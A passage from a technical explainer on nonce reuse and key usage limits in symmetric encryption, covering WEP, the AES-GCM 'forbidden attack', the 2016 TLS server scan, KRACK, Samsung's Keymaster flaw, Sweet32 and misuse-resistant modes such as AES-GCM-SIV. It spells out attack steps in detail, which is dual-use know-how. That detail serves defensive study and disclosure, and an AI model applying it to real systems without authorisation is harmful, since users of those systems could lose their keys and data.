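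WEP misused RC4, but the cipher was also weaker than its record in SSL suggested. Mantin and Shamir had already found that the second byte of its keystream is biased even when keys are properly random. Researchers later used such biases to recover text that a browser sends many times, such as a login cookie. In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, prohibited RC4 in every version of the protocol.

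### A checksum used as an authentication tag

Replacing RC4 with a better stream cipher would not have protected WEP packets from tampering, since any stream cipher lets an attacker flip chosen bits of the message. The CRC-32 checksum was supposed to catch this, but a CRC is linear, so c(M ⊕ Δ) = c(M) ⊕ c(Δ) for a message M and any pattern Δ of bits to flip. (The version in WEP adds a constant that depends only on the message's length, which the attacker can cancel.) Without the key or full knowledge of the message, an attacker can XOR Δ into the encrypted message and c(Δ) into the encrypted checksum, and the receiver will decrypt M ⊕ Δ with a matching checksum.

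Borisov and colleagues used this to make the access point decrypt packets for the attacker. The attacker intercepts a packet on its way to the internet, flips bits to change the destination address, corrects a separate checksum in the packet's header, and resends the packet. The access point then decrypts it and forwards it to the attacker's computer.

Another attack on WEP works without an internet connection and reveals one bit at a time. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, computes its own checksum by adding up a packet's contents in 16-bit words. Two bits that are 16 places apart therefore count equally in the sum. If the attacker flips both, the sum stays the same if the bits differed and changes if they were equal. The recipient acknowledges a packet only if the checksum is correct, so the attacker learns whether the bits differed by watching for a reply. Repeating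 this for other pairs reveals almost the whole message.

The checksum also used no key, so anyone who knew the keystream for one IV could compute the checksum of a new message, encrypt both and send a valid packet. WEP's login procedure revealed such a keystream. The access point sent a random 128-byte challenge unencrypted, and the laptop returned the same bytes encrypted. An eavesdropper who XORed the two had enough keystream to answer every later challenge until someone changed the key.

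An authentication tag would have stopped these forgeries. An attacker can alter the first packet sent under a new key as easily as any other, so changing keys more often would not have prevented them.

### What manufacturers could not fix

The standard recommended a new IV for each packet but did not require it. A card that used the same IV for every packet would have complied, so a receiver that rejected repeated IVs risked rejecting packets from a compliant card. Stubblefield and colleagues had heard of cards that alternated between two IVs. Those cards resisted the key-recovery attack because they produced too few different IVs, but they used the same keystream for every other packet.

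A careful manufacturer could make its devices save their place in the IV sequence or offer longer keys, but it could not widen the IV, hash the key or replace the checksum without making its packets unreadable to other companies' products. Frequent key changes helped only partly. Stubblefield and colleagues recommended changing the key about every 10,000 packets, but with random IVs there is a 95% chance that at least two of those packets share an IV.

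The committee evidently knew that keystreams must not repeat, since it included an IV to prevent this. David Wagner had described the danger of joining an IV to an RC4 key in a message posted in 1995, four years before the 1999 edition of the standard, and Fluhrer and colleagues credit that message for the simplest version of their attack. Borisov and colleagues, including Wagner, argue that a public review by cryptographers would almost certainly have removed many of the flaws. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the weakness of CRCs against deliberate changes was already well known, and a reviewer would probably have spotted at least that. The standard cost hundreds of dollars, which discouraged outsiders from examining it.

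Both teams advised owners to treat their wireless networks as outside the firewall and to encrypt traffic separately until a replacement arrived. Later Wi-Fi standards replaced WEP, but in 2017 researchers found that they could make devices using one of them, WPA2, reuse nonces too.

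## Repeated nonces in AES-GCM

Unlike WEP, AES-GCM has a strong cipher and an authentication tag that depends on a secret key. By 2016 it was the most widely used cipher in TLS, mainly because researchers had found attacks on the older choices, RC4 and CBC. Cryptographers liked it less. In *AES-GCM Nonce reuse issues in TLS*, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck summed up the mood as "everybody uses GCM, but nobody likes it". One reason is that a single repeated nonce can let an attacker recover the key used to compute the tags.

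### How AES-GCM makes a tag

GCM stands for Galois/Counter Mode. The sender does the following, where Enc means encrypting one 16-byte block with the AES key:

1. Choose a 12-byte nonce and append a four-byte counter to it. The counter values 1, 2, 3 and so on give the blocks J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on.
2. Encrypt J₁, J₂, … and XOR the results with the message blocks to get the ciphertext blocks C₁, C₂, …. This is ordinary counter mode.
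3. Compute the hash key H = Enc(0), the encryption of a block of zeros.
4. Start with X = 0. For each ciphertext block, XOR the block into X and multiply the result by H. Do the same once more with a block L that records the message's length, and call the final result S.
5. Compute the mask M = Enc(J₀) and send the tag T = S ⊕ M with the ciphertext.

AES-GCM can also authenticate data that it doesn't encrypt, such as a packet header, by putting that data through step 4 before the ciphertext.

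The multiplication in step 4 takes place in a finite field, a number system in which adding two blocks means XORing them and in which one can divide by anything except zero. For a message of two blocks, step 4 gives C₁H, then (C₁H ⊕ C₂)H, and after the length block the tag is

T = C₁H³ ⊕ C₂H² ⊕ LH ⊕ M.

The tag is therefore a polynomial in H, with the ciphertext blocks as coefficients, plus the mask M. An attacker sees everything in this equation except H and M. H is the same for every message under one key, while M depends on the nonce. If M is new each time, it hides the value of the polynomial, so the tags reveal nothing useful about H. An attempt to alter a two-block message will then almost certainly fail, because at most three of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of H would make it work.

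### The forbidden attack

Suppose the sender encrypts two one-block messages of equal length under the same nonce. Both tags then contain the same mask:

T₁ = C₁H² ⊕ LH ⊕ M,

T₂ = C₂H² ⊕ LH ⊕ M.

XORing the equations cancels M, and here LH as well:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)H².

H is a root of the polynomial (C₁ ⊕ C₂)X² ⊕ (T₁ ⊕ T₂), and the attacker knows both coefficients. Every element of this field has exactly one square root, so the attacker can recover H by dividing T₁ ⊕ T₂ by C₁ ⊕ C₂ and taking the square root.

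A toy version with three-bit blocks shows the arithmetic. In a field of eight elements, the powers of 2 can run 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 7, 5, then 1 again. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. Let H = 6, which is 2⁴, so H² = 2⁸ = 2. Let L = 4 and M = 7.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext C | 5 | 3 |
| CH² | 1 | 6 |
| LH | 5 | 5 |
| Mask M | 7 | 7 |
| Tag T (XOR of the last three rows) | 3 | 4 |

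The attacker sees the ciphertexts and the tags, and computes T₁ ⊕ T₂ = 7 and C₁ ⊕ C₂ = 6. Since 7 is 2⁵ and 6 is 2⁴, H² = 7/6 = 2, so H is the square root of 2, which is 6. To forge a message, the attacker flips the last bit of the first ciphertext, turning 5 into 4. This changes the tag by 1 × H² = 2, from 3 to 1. The receiver computes 4 × 2 = 3, then 3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 7 = 1, and accepts.

With longer messages, the polynomial has a higher degree and can have several roots. A TLS record, the unit in which TLS sends data, holds up to 16,384 bytes, or 1,024 blocks, so there could be about a thousand candidates for H. Böck, Zauner and colleagues note in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* that the list of candidates is usually short in practice. If the sender repeats another nonce, the attacker gets a second list and looks for the value that appears on both.

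The two messages that shared a nonce also shared a keystream, so they lose their secrecy, as in WEP. An attacker who has H can also alter any message sent under the same key, including those whose nonces never repeated, and correct the tag to match. If the attacker knows what a message contains, they can replace the text completely. But H does not reveal the AES key, so someone who only listens still can't read the other messages. The US National Security Agency, in a comment published in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021), describes the attack as letting an adversary "learn the key", which is true only of the authentication key.

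Antoine Joux described the attack in 2006 in a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, which was then standardizing GCM. He called it the "forbidden attack" because the usual rules of cryptanalysis don't allow repeated nonces. NIST kept the design and made nonce uniqueness a requirement. The requirement, as quoted in Packt's *GCM security*, is that the chance of ever using the same nonce and key on different inputs must be no more than 2⁻³², or about one in four billion.

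### Servers that repeated nonces

TLS 1.2, which dates from 2008, builds the 12-byte nonce from two parts. Four bytes come from the handshake at the start of a connection and stay fixed. The sender chooses the other eight bytes and transmits them, unencrypted, with each record. The standard required these eight bytes to be unique but gave developers no clear instructions for choosing them. A counter is the easiest safe method, and the TLS servers in all five cryptographic libraries that Böck and colleagues examined used one. Four started at zero, while OpenSSL started at a random value.

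Since the eight bytes are public, anyone can look for repeats by connecting to a server and reading them. Böck and colleagues found about 48.4 million internet addresses that accepted HTTPS connections, and in January 2016 they collected first 10 and then 100 nonces from each server that would supply them. They found 184 devices that repeated a nonce, or about one for every 263,000 addresses. That is probably an undercount, since the test could not catch a server that repeats a nonce only after its first hundred records. The main patterns, which cover most of the 184, were these:

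| Eight-byte values the device sent | Devices |
|---|---|
| A random value once, then zero every time | 84 |
| 0100000003001741 twice, then a counter from a random start | 66 |
| Zero every time | 23 |
| Some other fixed value twice, then a counter from a random start | 4 |

A developer who compared only the first two nonces from a device in the largest group would have seen nothing wrong.

The affected sites included pages of the credit card company VISA, the Polish banking association and the German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse. Böck and colleagues wrote a working exploit for an attacker who controls the victim's local network, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot. The attacker first gets the victim's browser to load a page that keeps requesting data from the vulnerable server, and records the encrypted replies until a nonce repeats. After computing H, the attacker sends the browser to a page on that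 server whose contents are public, XORs the known text out of the reply and XORs malicious code in. The browser runs the code as if the server had sent it, so the code can read whatever the site shows the victim, even though the other records remain secret.

Devices that repeated a nonce only once per connection were vulnerable too. If several candidates for H remain, the attacker can try one. A wrong guess only makes the browser and server open a new connection, and the attacker can try again.

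### An ignored error code

The value 0100000003001741 looks like leftover data from a computer's memory, and Böck and colleagues found a way it could have become a nonce. OpenSSL drew the first eight-byte value from its random number generator. If the generator failed, the function that called it returned an error code, but the code one level up ignored the error and continued, using whatever the memory already held as the nonce.

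The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. One owner of an affected device said it ran a modified copy of OpenSSL 1.0.1j. Radware, whose load balancers (devices that spread traffic over several servers) sent the same value, said the devices used code or hardware from the chip company Cavium. A faulty random number generator in a Cavium chip, combined with the unchecked error, could explain the value. When the researchers made OpenSSL's generator fail on purpose, it sent a similar-looking value, 010000a60000012c. But they could not complete a connection to their broken version, whereas the devices on the internet worked normally, so the explanation is incomplete. It also doesn't account for the devices that sent zeros.

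An OpenSSL developer added the missing check in February 2015, eleven months before the scan. Evidently, some products with their own modified copies of OpenSSL still did not include the check. Similarly, products built on bitcore kept its short nonces after the library's maintainers had fixed the problem.

Most of the owners whom the researchers contacted never answered. Radware fixed its products and published an advisory.

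More than 70,000 other devices sent values that looked random. Their problem is much less urgent, because random eight-byte values are likely to repeat only after terabytes of traffic on one connection. IBM, whose Lotus Domino servers accounted for about 7,700 of the devices, confirmed the problem and released an update, as did the load balancer maker A10. Sangfor, a Chinese maker of network equipment with 19,120 devices on the list, did not reply. About 9,600 devices identified themselves as one version of Microsoft's web server, but Microsoft said that its TLS software always used a counter. The most likely explanation is that another company's equipment in front of those servers handled the encryption.

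Many devices from the security company Check Point also seemed to use random nonces, but the company explained that it generated them with a shift register, a simple circuit that steps through all 2⁶⁴ − 1 nonzero values in a scrambled order before repeating any. This is as safe as a counter, so Böck and colleagues removed these devices from the count.

*GCM nonce reuse bugs as an example of easy to misuse crypto*, by Böck and Zauner, quotes an earlier blog post by Adam Langley of Google, who had checked the 200,000 most popular websites and found none with random nonces. The later scan covered about 240 times as many addresses, so it included far more of the obscure software and network equipment where the mistakes turned up.

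### TLS 1.3 and a fault that came back

TLS 1.3, the next version, no longer lets the developer choose the nonce. Each side computes it by XORing a count of the records with a secret value from the handshake, and never transmits it, which saves eight bytes per record. Because the receiver computes the nonce itself, records encrypted with a different nonce fail the tag check, so a developer can discover the error by connecting to someone else's software. In TLS 1.2, the receiver takes the eight bytes from the record and decrypts it even if they are always zero.

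TLS 1.2 could have done the same, because both sides already counted records and the tag authenticated the count. Preuß Mattsson reports in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that NIST has decided to revise its GCM standard, and that the proposed changes include explicit approval of TLS 1.3's nonce construction.

In August 2026 wolfSSL, a company that specializes in cryptography, disclosed a flaw in wolfProvider, a plug-in that lets programs built on OpenSSL use wolfSSL's cryptography. The plug-in generated the eight bytes once per connection and never changed them, so every AES-GCM record in a TLS 1.2 connection used the same nonce. The 2016 devices had the same flaw. Lutra Security's *wolfProvider reuses the AES-GCM nonce on every TLS 1.2 / DTLS 1.2* (2026) gives the severity as 7.4 out of 10 and lists version 1.2.2, which increments the value after each record, as the fix.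 TLS 1.3 connections were unaffected.

OSV's *CVE-2026-81020* reports the same fault in a sister product, wolfEngine. OSV's *CVE-2026-81341* describes a similar fault in wolfEngine's AES-CCM, another authenticated encryption mode. The code that assembled the records left the nonce field for the cipher to fill in, but the cipher read the field as though it already held a nonce, so each relied on the other to meet the usage condition.

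Four months earlier, wolfSSL's main library had turned out to repeat nonces with ARIA, a Korean block cipher, again in GCM and only in TLS 1.2. The eight bytes stayed at zero. NVD's *CVE-2026-5446 Detail* limits the fault to a non-default version of the library that companies build to satisfy Korean regulations, so few systems can have had it. According to Anthropic's *ARIA-GCM Nonce Reuse in TLS 1.2 Record Encryption in wolfSSL*, the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the fault by analyzing the source code, and nobody had reproduced it in running software by the time of the report.

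GCVE's *Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption*, a catalogue page that predates the August disclosures, lists 78 vulnerabilities of this type. The count covers all ciphers and includes only reported cases, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

### KRACK: a counter that restarted

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Mathy Vanhoef, 2017) showed that even devices that correctly followed the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 could restart their nonce counter without changing the key. The attack is usually called KRACK.

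When a device joins a WPA2 network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. After the third message, the device installs the key, sets the packet counter that supplies its nonces to the initial value, and sends the fourth message. Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message sends the third one again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

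With CCMP, the usual AES-based choice in WPA2, an attacker can decrypt packets and replay old ones but can't forge new ones. With GCMP, which uses GCM, the attacker can also forge packets using the forbidden attack.

Researchers had studied WPA2 for more than a decade and had proved both of its main parts secure. One proof showed that the four messages keep the key secret, and another covered the encryption, which is secure only if nonces don't repeat. But the first proof didn't address how many times a device might install the key, so neither proof established that nonces wouldn't repeat once the parts were combined. The people who combined them broke this condition, though no developer had misread anything.

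Unlike the faults in WEP, this one could be fixed without changing the packets. A device only has to avoid resetting the counter for a key it is already using, so owners could update their devices one at a time.

### Samsung's phone keys

The software that protects cryptographic keys on Samsung's Galaxy phones let an attacker choose the nonces, as Rogaway's security game allows, but also repeat them, which the game forbids. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool found the flaw by reverse-engineering the software, and estimated in *Trust Dies in Darkness* (2022) that it affected about 100 million devices.

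These phones have an isolated area of the processor, called TrustZone, that should keep keys safe even if an attacker takes over Android completely. A program in TrustZone called Keymaster creates an app's keys and encrypts them with AES-GCM under a wrapping key that never leaves the secure hardware. Android stores the encrypted keys, known as blobs. When the app needs a key, it sends the blob back to Keymaster, which decrypts it and uses the key inside TrustZone.

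On the Galaxy S9, Keymaster derived the wrapping key from values that an attacker in control of Android could set or keep the same. It also let the caller specify the nonce. To recover a secret key K_A from its blob B_A, the attacker reads the unencrypted nonce from B_A, then asks Keymaster to import a known key, K_B, with the same nonce and app details. Both keys are then encrypted with the same keystream, so XORing the two ciphertexts and K_B gives K_A, as with two WEP packets, and the attacker doesn't need H. Shakevsky and colleagues recovered AES, RSA and ECDSA keys this way.

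The Galaxy S10, S20 and S21 mixed 16 fresh random bytes into the wrapping key of each blob. An attacker could still repeat a nonce, but never under the same wrapping key, so the repeat was harmless. But these phones also contained unused code for an older blob format without the random bytes, and an attacker could request that format when an app created a new key. Shakevsky and colleagues used this downgrade on a Galaxy S10 to extract the private key that a sample app used to log in to a website. They could then log in without the owner's fingerprint or consent, and could have done so from a different device.

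Samsung rated both flaws as high severity. It removed the option to set the nonce in August 2021 and the old format in October. The attacker needs extensive control of Android first, but TrustZone exists to protect keys from such an attacker. Shakevsky and colleagues blame the interface and argue that Keymaster should always have generated the nonce itself. They also suggest AES-GCM-SIV, a variant designed to tolerate repeated nonces.

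The older Galaxy S8 was safe because its Keymaster ignored any nonce from the caller. Ignoring the caller's nonce helps only if the library generates a new one. RustSec's *Low-level GCM ignores the operation nonce*, a 2026 advisory, describes a Rust library, dcrypt-algorithms, that required a nonce with every message but used the one it had received when the program set up the cipher. A developer who supplied a different nonce each time still encrypted every message under the same one. Version 2.0.0 uses the caller's nonce.

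## How much data one key may protect

A program must eventually change its keys even if it never repeats a nonce. Each block it encrypts under a key, and each forgery an attacker attempts, slightly weakens the security guarantee. This does not change how the program behaves, and the proof gives no point at which security ends. Someone therefore has to choose an acceptable probability of a successful attack and calculate how much data the key can encrypt within that limit.

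### From a probability to a number of messages

The bound, like Rogaway's for counter mode, exists because AES keystream blocks never repeat, while random blocks occasionally would. A sequence of σ random blocks contains about σ²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so an attacker who checks for repeats has an advantage of about σ²/2¹²⁹.

AES-GCM calls AES once for each block of a message, once per message for the mask M, and once for the hash key H. For q messages with s blocks in total, that makes s + q + 1 calls, so

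advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹.

Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, turn bounds like this into limits. (AEAD is the usual abbreviation for authenticated encryption that also covers unencrypted data such as headers.) If no message is longer than L blocks, s is at most qL, and the advantage stays below a chosen p as long as

q ≤ (√p × 2^64.5 − 1)/(L + 1).

In their example, p is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, and L is 128 blocks (2,048 bytes), enough for an ordinary internet packet. Since √p is 2⁻²⁵, the limit is about 2^39.5/129, which is six billion messages or 12 terabytes. Because the limit is proportional to √p, making p 100 times smaller reduces the limit to a tenth.

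Going over the limit does not suddenly expose the messages. In counter mode, an attacker who knows one keystream block learns only that no other keystream block is the same, which rules out one of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of an unknown message block. The attacker can combine these exclusions if the sender encrypts the same secret many times, but this is slow. In CBC, a repeated ciphertext block reveals much more, as a later example shows.

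Forgeries have a separate limit. An attempt to alter a message of L blocks succeeds for at most L + 1 values of H, so v attempts succeed with probability of at most about v(L + 1)/2¹²⁸. Günther and colleagues use twice that bound, again to allow for AES not being truly random. It grows in proportion to v, not to its square, and in their example it permits 2⁶⁴ attempts. Short tags lower the limit drastically. At the same probability, one variant of AES-CCM with 64-bit tags permits only 2¹³, or 8,192, failed attempts.

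When a system changes keys, its total risk includes the risk to every key, because an attacker may be content to break any one of them. Suppose the system encrypts D blocks in total and changes the key after every B blocks. It uses D/B keys, and the attacker's advantage against each is about B²/2¹²⁹, which adds up to about DB/2¹²⁹. Changing keys ten times as often therefore cuts the total risk to a tenth, but the risk from earlier keys remains. Günther and colleagues give a bound of the same form for AES-GCM in TLS 1.3, with a constant four times as large.

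### The cap for random nonces

A program that draws its 96-bit nonces at random must also stop before a repeat becomes likely. This limit matters more than the one above, since a single repeated nonce can expose the authentication key. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST standard for GCM, caps such a program at 2³² messages per key. By the birthday formula, the probability of a repeat is then

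(2³²)²/(2 × 2⁹⁶) = 2⁻³³,

which is within the 2⁻³² that NIST allows.

A server that encrypts 1,000 messages a second reaches the cap in 50 days. The cap is on the number of messages, whatever their size, so a program that encrypts 16-byte values must change its key after only 69 GB. The cap also limits the risk only for each key separately. If a service has a million keys and uses each one up to the cap, the chance of a repeat under at least one of them is about one in 8,600, which is uncomfortably high for a failure this serious.

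### The limits in force

The 2007 edition of NIST's standard still applies. NIST announced in March 2024 that it would revise the standard, but it had no draft text when it published its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in June 2026. The call proposes a wider variant, wGCM, which uses a cipher with 256-bit blocks, takes 192-bit nonces and allows up to 2⁶⁴ messages per key. Within that limit, the probability of a repeated nonce would stay below 2⁻⁶⁴ even if a program chose every nonce at random.

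For TLS 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, allows 2^24.5 full-size AES-GCM records, about 24 million, under one set of keys. A record holds up to 2¹⁴ bytes, so the limit in bytes is

2^24.5 × 2¹⁴ = 2^38.5 ≈ 389 GB.

A connection running at 10 gigabits per second reaches the limit in about five minutes. The software must switch to new keys or close the connection before then. This was only a recommendation until the IETF made it mandatory in the 2026 edition of the standard.

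QUIC, the transport protocol used by the newest version of HTTP, has a lower limit of 2²³ AES-GCM packets per key (Thomson and Turner, 2021, *Using TLS to Secure QUIC*), presumably because the limit must also be safe for packets much larger than usual. QUIC endpoints must also count packets that fail the tag check and stop using the key after 2⁵² of them. TLS doesn't need this count because a single failed check ends the connection.

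| Rule | Limit for one key | Data at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AES-GCM with random 96-bit nonces | 2³² messages | 6.4 TB in 1,500-byte messages |
| TLS 1.3, AES-GCM | 2^24.5 full-size records | 389 GB |
| QUIC, AES-GCM | 2²³ packets | 12.6 GB in 1,500-byte packets |
| Example by Günther and colleagues, AES-GCM | 2^32.5 messages of up to 2,048 bytes | 12 TB |
| Example by Günther and colleagues, AES-CCM | 2³⁰ messages of up to 2,048 bytes | 2.2 TB |

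The AES-GCM limits differ mainly because they are based on different probabilities and message sizes. TLS aims for a confidentiality advantage below 2⁻⁶⁰, about a thousand times stricter than the 2⁻⁵⁰ in the example. ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative to AES-GCM in TLS, has no comparable limit on encryption. Its keystream blocks can repeat, as random ones would, so an attacker learns nothing from counting repeats.

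Developers have had to gather such figures from research papers that use inconsistent notation, so Günther and colleagues set out to collect them in one document. Wood posted the first version as an individual draft in May 2020, and that August it became a candidate document of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the IETF. The version of 3 September 2026 was still waiting for the IRTF chair and had not become an RFC, the form in which both bodies publish finished documents. The RFC will be informational, so nobody will have to follow it.

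### Sweet32: 64-bit blocks past their limit

Ordinary traffic can exceed the limit for a cipher with 64-bit blocks. The birthday bound is 2³² blocks of eight bytes, about 34 GB, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour. Two such ciphers were still widely used in 2016. Blowfish was the default in OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, and about 87% of HTTPS servers supported Triple-DES, although only 1–2% of connections used it.

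Cryptographers had known for years that encrypting too much data under one key with a 64-bit block cipher was dangerous. According to *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016), people dismissed the danger as impractical because an attacker had to know part of the plaintext and learned only a few secret bits per gigabyte. The paper's Sweet32 attack showed that a few bits per gigabyte could be enough in practice.

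Their attack exploits CBC, which encrypts a message block mᵢ as cᵢ = Enc(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁). If two ciphertext blocks cᵢ and cⱼ are equal, the inputs to the cipher must have been equal too, so

mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁.

The attacker can see the right-hand side. If mⱼ is known text and mᵢ is part of a login cookie, the equation gives that part of the cookie. The attack works even when IVs are unpredictable and never repeat.

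To produce enough traffic, the attacker gets the victim to open a web page whose JavaScript keeps sending requests to the target site. The browser attaches the same cookie to each request, and the attacker records the encrypted traffic. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that recovering a 16-byte secret would take 2^36.6 blocks, or 785 GB. That many blocks produce about 290 collisions, but most are useless because the attacker already knows both blocks. A four-kilobyte request has 512 blocks, and the secret fills two of them. About one collision in 256 involves a given secret block, so 290 collisions should reveal each of the two roughly once.

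The experiments went slightly better than predicted. They recovered a login token in 18.6 hours from 705 GB of traffic over an OpenVPN connection with Blowfish, and a cookie in 30.5 hours from 610 GB over HTTPS with Triple-DES.

The web attack works only if the server chooses Triple-DES and keeps one connection open throughout. Among 11,483 HTTPS servers of popular sites, 226 chose Triple-DES with a modern browser, and 72 of those, or 0.6% of the total, also accepted at least 800,000 requests on one connection. The common web servers Apache and Nginx closed the connection after 100 requests by default, which happened to prevent the attack.

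Wong (2016), in *About Sweet32*, could not imagine the attack being practical, though he thought faster connections might change that. His objection is reasonable for the web, where the victim would have to leave a malicious page running for more than a day. It is weaker for OpenVPN's pre-shared-key mode, where keys do not expire and an attacker can collect traffic for months.

Bhargavan and Leurent recommended AES or, failing that, a new OpenVPN key after every 64 MB. By the same arithmetic, 785 GB of traffic with this rekeying would produce about 0.02 collisions instead of 290. They also criticized standards bodies for advising a key change only just before 2³² blocks, when the security guarantee has nearly gone. Many programs, they noted, enforced no limit.

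### Who counts the messages

AES raised the birthday bound from 34 GB to about 300 billion GB, so few connections come near it. But a busy system can reach the stricter limits in the table, and a developer can easily overlook them. Günther and colleagues point out that the standard interface for authenticated encryption restricts things like message length but does not describe usage limits.

The TLS standard makes TLS implementations responsible for changing keys in time. But Preuß Mattsson wrote on the TLS mailing list that OpenSSL leaves this entirely to the application, and that other libraries very likely do the same. He called it "poor security design" and proposed that libraries change keys automatically after a set amount of data or time.

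The receiver won't detect an overrun either. The IETF advises receivers not to enforce the limits, because later research may change them. Testing whether a server complies would require downloading 389 GB from it over a single connection, so a survey of many servers would need a very large amount of data transfer. The Sweet32 scan doesn't provide a figure for AES, because it looked at an older cipher and counted servers that would have permitted an overrun, whether or not one had happened. It is therefore hard to estimate how many systems exceed the AES-GCM limits.

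Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can encrypt the passwords and other data it stores. One option uses AES-GCM with random nonces and relies on administrators to count the writes under each key. *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest*, a page in the Kubernetes documentation, states that they must replace the key every 200,000 writes, and recommends the option only if they have automated the replacement. This limit is very cautious, since the probability of a repeated nonce after 200,000 messages is about 2⁻⁶², and NIST's cap is more than 20,000 times as high. The page doesn't explain the limit.

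A system that makes ten writes a second would need a new key every five and a half hours, and few people would change keys by hand that often. The administrator must first add the new key to every control server as a second key and restart the Kubernetes API software on each, so that all of them can read data encrypted with it. The administrator then backs up the new key, because losing it means losing the data it encrypted, and moves it to first place, where Kubernetes uses it for new data.

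### Longer nonces and derived keys

XChaCha20, a variant of the ChaCha20 stream cipher, makes random nonces safe by extending them to 192 bits. It derives a new key from the main key and the first 128 bits of the nonce, then runs ordinary ChaCha20 under that key with the remaining 64 bits as its nonce. After 2⁶⁴ messages, the probability that a random nonce has repeated is about 2⁻⁶⁵. A program sending a million messages a second would need more than 500,000 years to send that many. Kubernetes offers XSalsa20, an older cipher built in the same way, and gives no rotation interval for it.

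A program can also keep AES-GCM and derive a fresh key for each message. Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* describes an option that does this by combining a secret seed with random data for every write. Repeating a nonce is then harmless unless the derived key also repeats. Samsung's later phones relied on the same protection, mixing 16 random bytes into each wrapping key.

Derived keys also raise the limit on data. For 2⁴⁰ messages of 128 blocks each, or D = 2⁴⁷ blocks in total, the bound under one key is about D²/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻³⁵. With a new key for each message, each key encrypts only B = 2⁷ blocks, and the bound falls to about DB/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁷⁵.

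In return, the program has to do an extra calculation for every message and store or send the longer nonce or random value. More keys also give an attacker more targets to guess, which is a good reason to derive 256-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Both designs still need a value that changes with every message. If every message uses an all-zero nonce under the same key, XChaCha20 repeats its keystream, just as AES-GCM does.

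## Encryption and signatures designed to survive misuse

Longer nonces and derived keys make accidental repeats rare, but neither helps a program that uses the same nonce for every message. A primitive is misuse-resistant if it loses only a small, stated part of its security when a developer breaks a usage condition. Some encryption schemes have this property for repeated nonces. Some signature schemes go further and compute the nonce themselves, so the developer doesn't have to generate a random number.

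### Authenticating first

Misuse-resistant encryption grew out of a narrower problem. In 2004 a standards committee was considering four methods for encrypting one key with another without a nonce, and nobody had proved any of them secure or even defined what security should mean for them. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2007), in *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption*, supplied a definition and a construction called SIV, short for synthetic IV, which they had first presented in 2006. With a nonce added, the sender does the following:

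1. Apply a keyed function F to the associated data (data to authenticate but not encrypt), the nonce and the message. The 16-byte result is the tag.
2. Encrypt the message in counter mode under a second key, with the tag as the IV.
3. Send the tag and the ciphertext.

The receiver decrypts with the tag as the IV, recomputes the tag from the decrypted plaintext, and returns an error if the two tags differ. AES-GCM encrypts first, using the developer's nonce, and then computes a tag from the ciphertext.

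F is a pseudorandom function, so its output on any new input looks random to someone without the key. Counter mode is secure with a random IV, and F supplies one whenever the message, nonce or associated data changes. If a program encrypts "cat" and "dog" under the same nonce, the tags differ, so the keystreams differ too, and XORing the ciphertexts does not cancel the keystreams. A forger needs the tag of an input that F has not yet processed, and a guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

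The security game lets the attacker repeat nonces freely. The attacker has either a real encryption box and a real decryption box, or a box that returns random bits and one that rejects everything. The rules forbid only sending exactly the same input to the encryption box twice and asking for the decryption of something that box produced. Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that, for q queries and an n-bit tag,

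advantage ≤ a₁ + a₂ + q/2ⁿ,

where a₁ is the advantage of some comparable attacker in telling F from a random function, and a₂ is the same for counter mode with random IVs. With AES for both parts, the total grows as σ²/2¹²⁸, as in ordinary counter mode.

SIV gives the usual guarantee of authenticated encryption if no nonce repeats. If a nonce repeats, forgery stays as hard as before, and an eavesdropper learns only whether the sender has encrypted the same message more than once with the same associated data and nonce.

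Even revealing that a message has repeated can matter when there are few possible messages. Suppose a door sensor always uses nonce zero and reports "open" or "shut". An eavesdropper sees two alternating ciphertexts, and after watching the door once can read every later report. Putting a message number in the associated data would prevent this, because F processes associated data the same way as the nonce. But a developer who reliably numbered messages could have used the number as a nonce instead.

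### AES-GCM-SIV

SIV with AES runs the cipher about twice per block, once for the tag and once for the keystream. Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, specified a faster version that uses the hardware support many processors have for AES-GCM. It takes a 12-byte nonce and works as follows:

1. Derive an authentication key and an encryption key from the main key and the nonce. With 128-bit keys, this means encrypting four blocks that contain the nonce and a number from 0 to 3, and keeping half of each result.
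2. Evaluate a polynomial much like AES-GCM's, using the authentication key, over the associated data, the message and a block that records their lengths.
3. XOR the nonce into the result, set its last byte's top bit to 0, and encrypt it with AES. The output is the tag.
4. Set the same bit of the tag to 1, and use that block as the starting counter to encrypt the message.

The forbidden attack on AES-GCM does not work here. Step 3 encrypts the polynomial's value with AES, so XORing two tags does not produce an equation that can be solved for the authentication key. The fixed bit in steps 3 and 4 ensures that AES never encrypts the same block for both a tag and keystream.

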